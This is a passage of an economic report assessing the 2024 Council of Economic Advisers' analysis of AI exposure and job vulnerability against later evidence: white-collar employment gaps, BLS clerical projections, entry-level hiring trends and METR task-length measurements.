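Finally, the Council recalculated its scores for every year from 2007 to 2022, using the 2007 averages and standard deviations throughout, to see how work had changed. By 2022 the average worker's performance requirements were nearly 0.3 standard deviations above the 2007 mean. About 80 percent of the increase came from changes within occupations, and the rest from shifts in employment between them. Requirements for the 25 activities outside the AI-exposed group rose by a similar amount, so the Council attributed the increase to general upskilling and probably not to AI.

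Vulnerable jobs were an exception. The median vulnerable worker's job was about as difficult as it had been in 2007, while exposed jobs with high requirements had become harder. The Council thought this lack of adaptation might make vulnerable occupations even more vulnerable.

Part of this contrast arises because the Council classified occupations by their difficulty at the end of the period. An exposed occupation that was near the median in 2007 and then became much harder would probably have ended up in the high-requirements group, while one that stayed the same would have been counted as vulnerable. A fairer test would classify occupations by their 2007 scores and follow them forward.

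### Why the tests could not isolate AI

The Council did not know which of these workers, or which of their employers, used AI. It also applied the same list of 16 AI-suited activities to every year, so it counted a billing clerk in 2007 as exposed to technology that did not yet exist. If billing jobs grew slowly after that, ordinary accounting software could easily be the reason.

AI exposure has a correlation of 0.29 with David Autor and David Dorn's measure of routine work, the kind that computers had been taking over for decades. The Council said that this overlap with earlier computerization made the separate effect of AI particularly hard to identify.

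Better-designed tests would still run into problems with the data. The Current Population Survey relies on people's own descriptions of their jobs, and research the Council cited suggests these descriptions overstate skilled employment. Imprecise answers may also explain why relatively few people reported the same occupation two years in a row. Administrative records that omit occupation can't be used to correct these errors.

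The Council had to use constant definitions to compare occupations over time, which can hide new kinds of work appearing and old ones disappearing. O*NET's ratings also lag, so an occupation's score for 2022 may reflect the work as it was several years earlier.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Researchers now have almost three more years of data. They have generally grouped workers by industry, age or newer measures of exposure to AI, so their results test the Council's prediction only indirectly.

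*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the most recent evidence, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The two organizations found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The organizations concluded that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

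The size of the gap is very uncertain. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, estimated a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using data up to February 2026. White-collar employment did not regain 1.5 million jobs over the following months, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of sectors and trend line.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI started the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. By early 2026 it had fallen 1.9 percent, while other private employment had risen 4.1 percent. Employers could hardly have reorganized around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Irwin and Brown reported that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring are other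 possible causes.

Output in these industries kept growing as employment shrank. This could be because AI allowed fewer people to do more work, or because firms had hired more people than they needed during the pandemic. The industry totals combine billing clerks with lawyers and engineers, so they cannot show whether the occupations the Council considered vulnerable did worse than the rest.

### Losses in clerical work

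Figures for individual occupations are closer to what the Council predicted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

The group lost only about 20,000 jobs on net, but it includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, the Daily Herald reported. Employment of secretaries outside medical, legal and executive offices fell by 31,030, or 1.8 percent.

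The Daily Herald also cited Goldman Sachs economists, who found that job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI is likely to replace people. Openings had fallen more gradually where AI is likely to assist people or has little effect. The Council drew much the same distinction with its difficulty score, so this is some of the better evidence in its favor.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerical employment to keep falling. Its *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other major occupational group. The table combines these projections with the Bureau's separate outlook for bookkeeping clerks and its figures for two other occupations, which TechInformed reported.

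| Occupation or group | Projected change in employment, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −6% |
| Customer service representatives | −5% |
| Sales and related occupations | −1.4% |
| Web developers | Nearly +4% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +7.3% |

The Council classed bookkeeping clerks as potentially vulnerable, and the Bureau expects their numbers to fall by 6 percent over a decade. But the Bureau also expects about 144,100 openings for them each year, which must come from people retiring or moving to other work. The occupation could therefore shrink without many layoffs.

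The Bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to shrink and employment of web developers to grow, though it classifies both occupations as having very high AI exposure. The Council was right that exposure alone is a poor guide to job losses.

These projections are weak evidence about AI, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed that technology would advance at its historical pace, and it had no data for estimating how AI's effect on productivity would differ between industries. It also assumed full employment in 2035, so its method could not have predicted mass unemployment. Some of the clerical decline probably continues a trend that the Council found had begun before generative AI.

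### The Council under President Trump

President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which is mainly about economic growth and international competition. In a short section on labor, the Council called the evidence on employment a "mixed picture". In April, it used nearly the same text for *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President.

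Three studies published in 2025 had mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment was falling for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as computer coding and customer service. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no correlation between AI exposure and unemployment rates. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment fell in sectors where AI could directly replace people but rose in others that relied on tasks AI could perform.

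The first two findings can both be true. Official statistics cannot count someone who has never had a job as an unemployed programmer, because she has no previous occupation. If employers mainly stop hiring beginners, employment among young programmers can fall without much change in programmers' overall unemployment rate. Johnston and Makridis's result supports the Council's 2024 view that exposure to AI can help or harm workers.

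In the White House chapter, the Council noted that overall unemployment was only 4.4 percent in December 2025. It also suggested that AI might increase employment through Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. For this to happen with labor, AI must make workers substantially more productive, the savings must lower prices, and demand must then grow faster than the labor needed per unit of output falls.

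This argument is about total employment, while in 2024 the Council mainly asked which workers might lose out. Cheaper bookkeeping could lead small businesses to buy more of it without creating any work for bookkeeping clerks. In both 2026 publications, the Council discussed labor without using its earlier exposure scores, difficulty scores or vulnerable category.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. It combines five outside measures, none of them the Council's. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau did not try to separate jobs that AI might replace from those it might assist, and it warned that high exposure does not imply job loss.

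### Older clerks or young entrants?

In 2024 the Council found that vulnerability rose with age and was greatest in lower-middle-wage jobs, especially in offices and transportation. Later projections mostly agree about which jobs are most vulnerable. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage range. The main areas were office support, retail and transportation.

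Retail is a partial exception, because the Council listed cashiers among its 25 least exposed occupations. But Ramírez and colleagues included other kinds of automation and broader economic trends, so their estimate can include job losses that have little to do with AI.

The evidence on age is less favorable to the Council. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied people at the start of their careers, and the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a modest fall in opportunities for beginners. Irwin and Brown reported that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share was almost unchanged.

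The Council's method could not have predicted this pattern, because it gave the same scores to a trainee programmer and one with twenty years' experience. The Council's warning was also about displacement, meaning the loss of existing jobs, which does not cover graduates who cannot find a first job.

This evidence does not show that older clerks are safe. The employer survey behind the customer service and secretarial figures does not record workers' ages, so it is unclear how those losses were split between older and younger workers. An employer that shrinks a department by not replacing people who leave protects its existing clerks but leaves fewer openings for young applicants. An older clerk who loses her job will also have fewer openings to apply for.

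### Does difficult work protect jobs?

The fall in early-career coding jobs fits poorly with the Council's assumption about difficulty, since creating software is near the top of O*NET's scale for creative thinking. AI has also improved in an order that the difficulty score would not predict. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers reported that AI's performance on a computer-coding test had risen from 4 percent to 72 percent between 2023 and 2024. But it judged that AI agents, which take actions to complete a task, still could not fully replace a remote executive assistant, its example of low-skill computer work. These agents often struggled with long sequences of actions.

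The assistant's job was therefore safer because its tasks were long, not because each step was hard. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that this protection was weakening, since the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months for six years.

Progress has since been faster. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the longest tasks AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Its tasks are largely software-based, and it measures their length by the time a skilled person would need. The length was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

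The Council's difficulty score is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, at least in software. It may still be a better guide to which occupations shrink, because employers need more than a model that succeeds half the time, and customers may want more software if it gets cheaper. Radiologists do difficult work that some people expected AI to take over, but their employment is historically high, according to the White House chapter.

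The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of 7.3 percent growth in computer and mathematical jobs also suggests that AI can become very good at an occupation's work without eliminating the occupation. But the Bureau warned that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past. METR's results make such rapid progress a serious possibility for software work.
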